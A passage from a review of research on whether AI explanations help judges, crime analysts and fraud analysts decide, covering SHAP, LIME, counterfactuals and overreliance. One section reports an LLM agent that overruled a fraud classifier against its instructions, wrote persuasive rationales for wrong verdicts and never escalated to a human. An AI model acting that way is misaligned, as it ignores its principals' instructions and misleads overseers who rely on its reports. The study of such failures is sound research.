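An earlier version did show the score and how it compared with other people's. The commission removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias. More than half of the judges said they would have preferred different information, including, for some, how the assessment was produced. "Show me the math," one said. The score is a sum of points, so listing the points for each feature would have been an easy and exact explanation, without LIME or SHAP. It might have made the instrument more interesting to judges, but it would not have made them want more pre-sentence reports.

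Overreliance has no clear meaning for this instrument, because a later conviction can't show that a suggestion to gather more information was wrong. Pruss's interviews also can't show how judges would react to a score they actually read. Only 17% of the 86 judges she approached took part, and they probably knew more about risk assessment than most judges, so disuse may be even more common among those who didn't.

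### Counterfactuals that judges mistook for facts

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed explanations to eight sitting judges in two states, all from districts that already used the PSA. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding on invented defendants whose details came from real cases in Iowa. The judges first made a decision based on the charge, the risk factors, the scores and a recommendation from A (least restrictive) to F. They then saw the explanation and could change their decision.

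The explanations were counterfactuals, not feature contributions. One box listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, and another listed changes that would have made it more restrictive. For example, one missed court date instead of two might have lowered the recommendation from D to C. The researchers hoped this would show judges how sensitive the recommendation was to small changes.

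Judges almost always mistook the counterfactual changes for new facts about the defendant. One concluded from them that the man now had only one missed court date. Several could not understand how the same defendant had become both more and less risky. After the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them because the actual defendant was still the same. The last four judges received extra training with concrete suggestions for using the counterfactuals. Afterwards, nearly all of them could explain the counterfactuals correctly, but they didn't use them either.

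Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training played a part. Judges are used to asking whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not what a formula's output would have been for someone with a different past. The misreading could do harm if a judge jailed someone because of a conviction that existed only in the explanation. This would be a new kind of error, caused by the explanation even where the recommendation was right.

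One judge described a use for counterfactuals. If a small change greatly altered the recommendation, this judge would start to question the PSA. If an old missed court date was decisive, the judge might ask the lawyers about it and give it less weight for someone who had since been through treatment. A display of feature contributions could prompt the same question. With either kind of explanation, the judge would need information from the hearing to recognize a bad recommendation, and lay participants in the recidivism experiments did not have that information.

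Another judge objected to a score of 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity because the young defendant had no record and only one charge. The researchers think the defendant's age had raised the score. A bar showing how much age contributed might have cleared up the misunderstanding and made the judge more willing to accept the score, but it would not have shown whether the score was right for this defendant.

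The judges gave different accounts of how they used the PSA. One claimed never to look at its recommendations in court. Another followed them when the score was very low or very high, and studied the risk factors when it was in the middle. A third believed judges had been told to defer to the PSA, although in training they had been told only that nobody could evaluate it if judges never followed it. These accounts may understate the PSA's influence, since in Dane County the judge agreed with it measurably more often when the judge had the printout.

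The study can't measure overreliance, because the invented defendants had no outcomes that could make a recommendation right or wrong. It also had no comparison group, and the judges announced a decision before they saw the explanation. People who commit to a decision are often reluctant to change it, as the veterinary radiologists were. But the judges' confusion was so consistent that showing them the explanation first would probably not have removed it.

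### Crime analysts who checked for themselves

Analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency search a database of about 37,000 cases for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. For *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six of these analysts use a machine-learning tool on real cases. The analyst chooses one offence, and the tool ranks others by the estimated probability that they are linked to it. Beside each probability are five coloured cells, for similarity of the offender's behaviour, distance, time between the offences, time of day and the victims' ages. The stronger the colour, the more that feature contributed to the score.

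This is a feature-importance explanation, and the researchers tracked where the analysts looked. Over 16 sessions, the analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they needed to look up cases in other databases. Distance came next, closely followed by similarity of behaviour. The analysts stopped looking at the probabilities partway down the list of 20, but kept looking at distance and similarity further down. The analysts clearly looked at the explanations, whereas in many lay experiments researchers can only guess whether participants read them.

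Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool displays the factors analysts need. But the cells also contain information about the crimes. Analysts have always cared whether two offences happened close together, so they would probably look at that column even if they weren't interested in how the model worked. Eye-tracking can't separate these two reasons for looking, or show whether a coloured cell changed anyone's mind.

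The tool also had a "behavioural matrix", a table of the specific behaviours that two or more offences had in common. It did not depend on the model's predictions, and it resembled tables that analysts already made by hand. Analysts opened the matrix 279 times across 16 sessions, and at least ten times in 12 of them. On 260 of those occasions, they compared a single offence with the original one. The researchers conclude that analysts only partly trusted the predictions and checked them against established methods.

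Use of the matrix varied a lot from person to person. One analyst had it open for 47 minutes in the first session, but opened it only once in each of the next two, for less than 20 seconds. Another had it open for 129 minutes in one session, longer than a session usually lasted, so it was probably often open while the analyst was looking at something else. Comparing behaviours is also a normal part of these analysts' work. There were no sessions without predictions or without explanations, so it is impossible to tell whether the explanations made the analysts check more or less.

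The analysts did point out one error, which was incorrect data in a separate chart comparing the five features across cases. The researchers discarded the results for that chart. This shows that the analysts were reading critically, but the error was in a display and not in a prediction.

One analyst wanted to remove features that seemed irrelevant to a particular case. Removing them would make the list easier to read, but it would hide their effect on the ranking if the model still used them.

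Every list contained at least one linked offence, although neither the analysts nor the researchers running the sessions knew this. Woodhams and colleagues do not report how often analysts identified the linked offences. Besides accepting a false link, an analyst who relies too much on a ranked list might stop searching after the first 20 cases and miss a linked offence further down. Measuring that second error would require some lists with no linked offence in the top 20, and this study had none.

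## Fraud detection experiments

Fraud researchers can fill two gaps left by the studies of judges and crime analysts, because they have past payments with known outcomes and can show the same professionals some payments with explanations and others without. Three experiments between 2021 and 2026 did this with professional fraud analysts, and an earlier one used students and a simplified task. LIME and SHAP displays did not make people significantly more accurate than they were with the model's score alone in any of the four experiments. Several kinds of explanation raised people's confidence in the two experiments that compared it with and without explanations. None of the four papers reports how often people accepted wrong recommendations, so their evidence on overreliance is indirect.

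### Alerts about income and school grades

A fraud alert is a prediction of fraud that someone has to check. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people tell correct alerts from false ones. They replaced fraud with subjects that their 159 participants, mostly students, would know something about.

In the larger of two experiments, 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course judged ten people whom a model had labelled as earning more than $50,000 a year. The model was a random forest (many decision trees whose results are averaged) that used five facts from census data. Participants saw each person twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. The difference was not significant,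 and a further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence than most null results, which often occur because the experiment was too small.

Participants had already given an answer when the SHAP values appeared, and may have been reluctant to change it. Weerts and colleagues avoided this problem in their other experiment, where 57 people, mainly graduate students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics grades. Each person saw some pupils with SHAP values and others without. Again there was no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, but this result is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

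The SHAP values influenced what people considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw them mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. In the census experiment, some groups adjusted the model's confidence when an explanation looked wrong. One group noticed that a capital gain had *lowered* someone's predicted chance of a high income, found this implausible, and concluded that the score was probably too low. Explanations are supposed to help in this way, but they did not make participants noticeably more accurate.

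Participants cited the model's confidence score more often than anything except the facts about the person. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because such scores often don't match how often the predicted outcome occurs. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether participants accepted more false alerts with SHAP.

### Three analysts at an online retailer

Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts accept or decline 1,300 real payments from November 2019. The retailer's model had scored all of these payments in its uncertain middle range, and the researchers chose them so that about half were fraudulent.

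The analysts worked first with the payment details alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the details, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in score at the points where the tree uses it.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
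|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate. The drop in accuracy had a $p$-value of 0.08, which counted as significant because Jesus and colleagues used a 10% threshold. Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, but none of the three groups with explanations differed significantly from the score-only group. Most of the apparent recovery came from analysts declining fewer legitimate payments. With LIME or TreeInterpreter, they caught only slightly more fraud than with the score alone.

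Part of SHAP's 8.7-point lead in accuracy over the score alone comes from the mix of fraudulent and honest payments in the samples. If exactly half of a group's payments are fraudulent, its accuracy is the average of the share of frauds caught and the share of honest payments accepted. The published rates average 60.1% with details only and 52.7% with the score. These differ from the reported accuracies, so neither group's sample can have been exactly half fraud. Correcting for this reduces SHAP's lead to 6.8 points.

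The experiment has no overreliance rate, and one would be hard to define because a score in the middle range amounts to "uncertain", which gives the analyst no clear recommendation to accept or reject. Such a score could still mislead an analyst, for instance if they took it as a sign that a suspicious payment was probably fine. This could explain why the share of frauds caught fell from 35.9% to 25.0%, but so could chance, because each of these groups included only about 100 frauds.

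The explanation method also changed which features analysts saw. For the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared an average of 53% of their six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available features across all its explanations. One of them appeared in nearly 90% of cases, so it was little help in seeing what was unusual about a particular payment. Analysts were less likely to say that LIME helped them decide faster.

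### The cost of a missed fraud

Accuracy treats a missed fraud and a blocked sale as equally bad, whatever the size of the order. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment with a measure closer to what the retailer cares about. Percent dollar regret is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in:

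$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{missed frauds}}\alpha v_i+\sum_{\text{blocked sales}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{honest orders}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of an order and $\lambda$ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of that value. A missed fraud costs $\alpha$ times the order's value. When an analyst blocks a legitimate order, $\beta$ is the probability of losing the sale and $\delta$ is the probability of losing the customer permanently.

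The researchers set $\lambda=3$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, and explain why in a longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Customers had come back 2.3 times a year on average, and the analysts thought few would leave over one declined payment. The data couldn't show how often customers try again with another card, so the researchers treated retrying and not retrying as equally likely. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order's value because the shop loses the goods and pays a surcharge, fraudsters may return, and card processors may impose penalties. Both versions of the paper print this weight as −3, but it has to be read as a cost of 3 because a negative value would make missed frauds a gain in the formula.

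Suppose an analyst reviews ten orders of $100 each, eight of them legitimate. Approving only those eight would bring in $8\times\$100\times 4=\$3{,}200$, including the customers' future spending. Approving a fraudulent order costs $300, and blocking a legitimate one costs $(0.5+0.1\times 3)\times\$100=\$80$.

| Decisions on the ten orders | Accuracy | Loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
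| One sale blocked | 90% | $80 | 2.5% |
| One fraud missed | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |
| Three sales blocked | 70% | $240 | 7.5% |
| All orders accepted | 80% | $600 | 18.8% |

A missed fraud is weighted at 3 and a wrongly blocked sale at 0.8, so an analyst who wrongly blocks three sales costs the retailer less than one who misses a single fraud, despite being far less accurate. Declining an order has the lower expected loss when its probability of fraud, $p$, is above about 21%, the point at which $3p=0.8(1-p)$.

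The weights are rough estimates, so Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated the results with many other combinations, including missed-fraud costs between one and six times the order's value. The groups did not differ significantly in regret with any combination. In interviews, the analysts said that managers often change the goal and may, for instance, expect faster reviews on Black Friday. No single set of weights would fit all situations.

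### Explanations with meaningless features

The same three analysts took part in the new experiment, which used payments they had not seen before. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the share of fraud at 15%, its actual level in the review range, and assigned 500 payments to each of seven groups. Analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would always decide correctly, but added ten minutes to the decision time.

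Two of the groups had placebo explanations, which looked like the real ones but had no basis in the model's reasoning. Random explanations showed six of the model's features, chosen and coloured red or green at random. Irrelevant explanations showed true facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If real explanations helped only because any extra information makes people look more carefully, placebos should help just as much.

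| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
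| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score raised accuracy significantly but hardly changed regret. The analysts blocked fewer honest payments, a mistake that costs the retailer little, and caught about as much fraud as before. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because accepting every payment would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any group. That policy would have been bad by the retailer's measure, with a regret of about 13% if fraudulent and honest orders had the same average value.

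Real explanations made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds respectively. Placebo explanations led to similar decisions, so there is no sign that the content of the real explanations helped.

#### Where the seconds went

The ten-minute penalty for each escalation accounts for much of the reported time. Escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2% when the analysts saw the score, which alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own time would then have fallen only from about 44 seconds to 38. For SHAP, roughly 6 of the extra 16 seconds come from a slightly higher escalation rate, and the analysts presumably spent the other ten or so reading. By the same arithmetic, random explanations added about 11 seconds to the analysts'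 own time, even though they contained nothing useful.

This estimate fits what the analysts said in interviews. One used the explanations as pointers to details worth checking, but only if earlier explanations had usually made sense. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense. The third carefully checked them against the data and expected to work faster after coming to trust them more. In normal use, that analyst might check less, which would save time but remove a chance to notice errors. The experiment was too short to show whether this happens.

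#### Fewer frauds caught

The paper gives too little attention to a possible drop in fraud detection. Analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone, but only 38% to 41% with each of the three real explanations. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a group of 500 payments with 15% fraud contains only about 75 frauds, so the comparison could miss a real difference. The average drop across the three methods was ten percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out that explanations led analysts to miss considerably more fraud.

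The order of the conditions may also explain the drop. The analysts saw payment details first, then scores, then SHAP explanations, and finally irrelevant placebo explanations. The share of payments they accepted rose from 71.7% at the start to about 86% in the last groups. They got no feedback on their decisions, so they may have become more lenient over time. That would also explain why they caught the least fraud with the irrelevant explanations, which gave them no reason to trust a payment. If the researchers had mixed all the conditions from the beginning, they could have separated this leniency from the effect of the explanations.

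The placebo results are encouraging about overreliance, because the analysts seem to have given the colours little weight. A random explanation is as likely to colour a feature green as red, regardless of its real effect. If the analysts had simply followed the colours, they should have made many more mistakes, but their regret was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, by contrast, random highlights made lay participants follow the model more often. Those participants could hardly do the task unaided, while the analysts had experience and could look at the whole payment record.

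### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of the earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, which they say attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment found a reliable improvement from adding explanations to a score, so on this question they conflict less than the later paper suggests.

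The score itself, however, lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to the share of fraud as one likely reason. Analysts who expect little fraud may do badly when half of the payments are fraudulent, and accepting most payments gives good accuracy only if fraud is rare. We can use the published rates to check how much of the difference the second point explains. The table shows the accuracy each set of rates would give at both shares of fraud if the analysts' behavior stayed the same.

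| What the analysts saw | 2021 rates, half fraud | 2021 rates, 15% fraud | 2024 rates, half fraud | 2024 rates, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 68.7% | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 63.9% | 81.8% |

At the same share of fraud, the analysts without the model were about equally accurate in both experiments, or a little better in the later one. The lower share of fraud therefore explains most of the rise in overall accuracy, but not the opposite effects of the score. With the 2021 rates and 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered accuracy by about five points.

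Chance could plausibly explain the rest. A difference between two groups of 200 payments has a standard error of about five points, and the 2021 result only just passed a lenient threshold. By the later study, the analysts had also gained experience with the experiment and could escalate doubtful payments instead of guessing. The later result is more trustworthy because the study used more payments and more realistic conditions, but both results depend on the same three people.

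The comparison also shows that accuracy can easily be misleading. With the 2024 rates, adding SHAP to the score hardly changes accuracy when 15% of payments are fraudulent, but lowers it by nearly five points when half are. The analysts' behaviour is the same in both columns. They accepted more payments with SHAP, which does little harm to accuracy when most payments are legitimate.

### Confidence without better decisions

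The explanations in the 2024 experiment did affect the analysts' confidence. According to the longer version, analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the payment details alone and 24% with the score. This rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase with SHAP was not significant. They also rated the available information more highly with each of the three methods.

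The group that saw LIME explanations was the most confident and the most accurate, but it also had the highest dollar regret, 11.6%. The differences in regret could be due to chance, but a company that chose the explanation method that made its analysts most confident would have picked the one with the worst financial result.

The analysts could tell good explanations from bad ones. With placebos, their confidence fell back to about where it was when they saw only the score. They also rated the information as worse than the payment details alone, even though those details were still on the screen. But their decisions barely reflected these judgements. They did not escalate more payments when they felt less confident, or fewer when they felt more confident.

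#### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues looked for the same pattern with more people and more kinds of explanation. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews in total. Five were professional fraud analysts, most of the others knew machine learning well, and 25 of the 37 had experience with Shapley values. Only one of the five data sets was about fraud; the others concerned health risks in pregnancy, income and two kinds of loan. For each case, participants saw a model's score, chose "risk" or "no risk", and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Some cases had no explanation, and the others had one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in a feature treated as absent.

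The researchers report odds ratios relative to cases with no explanation. For confidence, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a higher rating were 1.5 times as large. The figures after "±" are standard errors.

| How the method fills in an absent feature | Odds ratio for accuracy | Odds ratio for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 |
| The average value | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 |
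| Any value in the allowed range (uniform) | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| Values from real cases (marginal) | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 |
| Values from real cases, drawn separately for each feature (joint-marginal) | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 |
| Values that fit the known features (conditional) | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 |
| Values from an altered case with a chosen model output (counterfactual) | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 |
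| Values from cases with scores in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 |

No version significantly improved accuracy. The researchers report that the average-value, conditional and counterfactual versions raised confidence. Based on the printed standard errors, the increase for the filtered conditional version is also significant at the usual 5% level, with a $p$-value of about 0.03, but it would not be significant after a correction for testing eight versions. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is a little too strong because, although all eight odds ratios are above 1, the increases for half of the versions could easily be due to chance.

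The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. If people without explanations were right 70% of the time, the 95% interval for the conditional version would run from about 61% to 77%. The experiment rules out very large effects, but not a gain or loss of a few points. The analysis combines all five data sets, so it doesn't show what happened in the fraud cases alone.

Explanations that people found clearer did not always make them more confident. They rated the joint-marginal version the clearest, but it did not raise confidence significantly. They found the filtered conditional version confusing, yet if anything it made them more confident. Technical measures of explanation quality did not predict confidence any better. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that explanations concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that such explanations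 are easier to use.

#### Is this overreliance?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the gap between confidence and accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output instead of checking it. They warn that explanations may encourage people to rely on the model too much. The concern is reasonable, but the gap does not show that explanations have this effect.

Suppose a reviewer accepts ten of 20 wrong scores, both with and without explanations. She feels strongly confident about two of the ten without explanations and about six with them. Her confidence is less justified with explanations, but her overreliance rate is 50% in both cases. Overreliance can also rise while accuracy stays the same. The paper does not report acceptance separately for right and wrong scores, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

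Its other results give no clear answer either. If explanations led people to check less, reviews should have become faster, but none of the versions significantly shortened the typical review, and two lengthened it by more than 10%. Participants' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.19. Overreliance could explain this, but so could the same cases being hard for both people and models. The published analysis estimates this effect for all reviews together, so it doesn't show whether explanations made the drop steeper. The researchers have released the individual reviews, including the model's prediction and the person's decision, so others could calculate the missing rates.

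Unjustified confidence could still be harmful, because an analyst who feels sure may not ask for a second opinion or may defend a wrong decision when a customer complains. The best available test is the escalation rate in the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, since a more confident analyst should escalate fewer payments. The rate was 2.2% with the score alone and between 2.6% and 3.2% with real explanations, so the extra confidence did not make analysts ask for help less often.

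### An AI agent that overruled the classifier

Since these experiments began, companies have started to use language models that investigate alerts and write reports on what they find. Unlike a feature-importance display, which shows what influenced a score, such a report gives reasons for a verdict. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (July 2026), Sharma used simulated mobile-money transfers to test how good these verdicts are.

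Sharma trained a classifier and selected 60 transfers with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. An AI agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model released in late 2024, investigated each one. It could look up the transfer's details, the classifier's score with the five largest SHAP values, the links between the accounts involved, and the most similar known fraudulent and legitimate transfers. It had to give a verdict and a written rationale.

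Treating every score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave the right answer in 43 cases (71.7%), while the agent was right in 39 (65.0%). The agent overruled the classifier eight times, always to declare a transfer honest, and six of those transfers were fraudulent. With so few disagreements, the difference could be due to chance, and a stronger language model might do better. But if the transfers were of equal value and the costs were those of Amarasinghe and colleagues, the six missed frauds would cost 18 times the value of one transfer, while the two corrections would save 1.6 times that value.

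One of these errors involved a transfer of 411,566.70 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave it a 0.677 probability of fraud, and the two largest SHAP values pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent described the score as the strongest evidence and said the nine senders might be suspicious, but it concluded that the transfer was honest because the most similar honest case was closer than the most similar fraud. The agent gave this kind of reason in all eight disagreements, although it had been instructed to treat the classifier's output as the strongest single signal.

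An analyst who reads such a report sees relevant facts, an acknowledgement of opposing evidence and a definite conclusion. To reject the conclusion, she would have to notice that the agent gave too much weight to one comparison. The evidence included SHAP values, but they did not prevent the mistake. The agent could also have passed doubtful cases to a human, but never did in 60 investigations.

Sharma writes that the coherent rationales were a source of misplaced confidence, but the study did not test this because it had no human reviewers. It does show that an AI agent can write a plausible argument for a wrong decision, and that on this sample its arguments for overruling the classifier were wrong more often than right. An experiment like the one by Amarasinghe and colleagues, with the agent's report as one of the conditions, could test whether fraud analysts accept these arguments more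 readily than a verdict alone or a SHAP chart.

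## Why people accept or reject explained advice

Explanations made fraud analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions, and in several experiments lay participants followed advice that came with highlights more often, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have proposed three main accounts of why this happens. In the competence account, people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In the effort account, people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the benefit of catching a mistake. In the intuition account, people override an AI only if their own sense of the case, its features or the AI's limits gives them a reason to.

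More than one of these accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If explanations mainly make the AI seem competent, designers should make them less impressive. If people don't check the advice because it takes too much effort, designers should make checking easier or mistakes more consequential. If people lack reasons to doubt the advice, a better-looking chart or a larger bonus won't give them any.

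### Explanations as a sign of competence

Lai and Tan's participants followed the model more often when they were shown random highlights, even though these contained no information about the model. This is good evidence for the competence account, which holds that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Random explanations did not have the same effect on the fraud analysts.

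Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for beliefs that might explain such an effect. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw a SHAP display with a few features. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half its answers were wrong. After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

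In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it transparent also tended to consider it competent and to hold it responsible, and people with either of these beliefs more often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. People who hold the AI responsible for the result also have less reason to check it, much as members of a team may leave the work to a colleague. However, among people with similar views on the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers.

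Only the first step of this chain is experimental, because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but not who trusted the AI. Participants also rated the AI after making all 12 decisions, so someone who had often switched to its answer may have called it competent to justify switching. A more direct test, based on the published correlations, implies that people who saw explanations gave up about 0.3 more right answers over the 12 cars than people who didn't, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The experiment therefore offers a plausible explanation of how SHAP displays could cause overreliance, but no clear evidence that they did.

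### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five studies with a total of 731 participants, using maze puzzles in which anyone can recognise a right answer. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted a route from the start to the recommended exit. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall somewhere, so people could check the AI by following the route instead of solving the maze.

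The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. The researchers had also expected a benefit in the 25 × 25 mazes. They argue that a small maze is so easy that the highlighted route saves hardly any work, while in a large one it replaces a long search with a short check.

The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving some participants written directions ("left, up, right") instead of the line. These participants accepted more wrong exits than people with the line did. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation at all. This counts against the competence account, since a long list of directions looks like careful reasoning and should have made people more trusting. However, the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example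 by calling the recommendations "suggestions", whereas a commercial product might try to build trust.

Participants accepted far fewer wrong exits when the explanation was easier. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong exit. When 114 people earned one cent for some mazes and 50 cents for others, they also accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. On a scale of 100 credits, they valued the highlighted route about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

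A simple inequality captures the reasoning behind these studies. Checking is worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,b>c,$$

where $q$ is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would expose the mistake, $b$ is the value of correcting it and $c$ is the cost of the effort. In a maze, $d$ is close to 1. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, checking is worth 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, and only 0.2 cents when it earns one cent. A highlighted route lowers $c$.

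The other two accounts concern different parts of the same inequality. An explanation that makes the AI seem competent lowers $q$. Intuition affects $d$, because people who know nothing about a task can miss a mistake however carefully they check.

One weakness of the effort account is that it can explain almost any null result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because the reviews were too easy to judge and the arguments about law-school questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but before the experiment, a fair test would measure how much effort checking takes, perhaps by how much pay people would give up to avoid it.

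### Whether feature importance makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful to a decision-maker only insofar as they help her verify the AI's recommendation. Knowing how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. If an AI recommends an exit from a maze, for example, a highlighted route lets anyone confirm the exit is right by checking that the route doesn't cross a wall. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

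Feature-importance displays usually don't help people check a prediction, because the bars add up to the score whether or not the prediction is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP displays don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right. The problem is worse for a defendant's risk score, because nobody can verify a prediction about the next two years on the day of the decision.

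Such a display leaves $d$ in the inequality roughly unchanged, which also limits how much a bonus can help. A bonus that makes people follow a line through a maze more carefully won't help them find a mistake that a bar chart doesn't show.

Long texts are a possible exception. Suppose a moderator has to decide whether a 2,000-word post contains a threat. If the AI recommends "threat" and highlights one sentence, she may be able to confirm the recommendation within seconds by reading that sentence. If the sentence is a joke, she has a good reason to doubt the recommendation, although there could still be a threat elsewhere. But if the AI recommends "no threat", she still has to read the whole post to check. At best, then, highlighting makes it faster to check that something is present, and only if a few words are enough to decide.

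The reviews and comments in most experiments were short, so highlights could save participants little reading. Highlights did reduce effort in the toxicity experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick, but accuracy stayed about the same. Reading only part of a comment takes less effort, but it doesn't make it easier to find out whether the classifier is right.

Feature importance can also prompt people to ask questions that they answer from sources outside the display, like the judge's question about an old missed court date. They then use the answer to verify the recommendation, and the bar only helps them decide more quickly what to ask. Experiments that limit people to the information on the screen can't measure this benefit.

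### When people look at an explanation

People may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) was designed to compare explanation formats, but the researchers noticed that participants spent little time on them. The 283 participants predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. In the study's second round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it.

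Other results suggest that this was mostly people saving effort on easy cases rather than being careless. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people were quicker on easy cases. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Across the study, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

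People read explanations less often when the AI agrees with them, as the effort account would predict, since agreement makes a mistake seem less likely. They are therefore also less likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake, even if it could expose the error.

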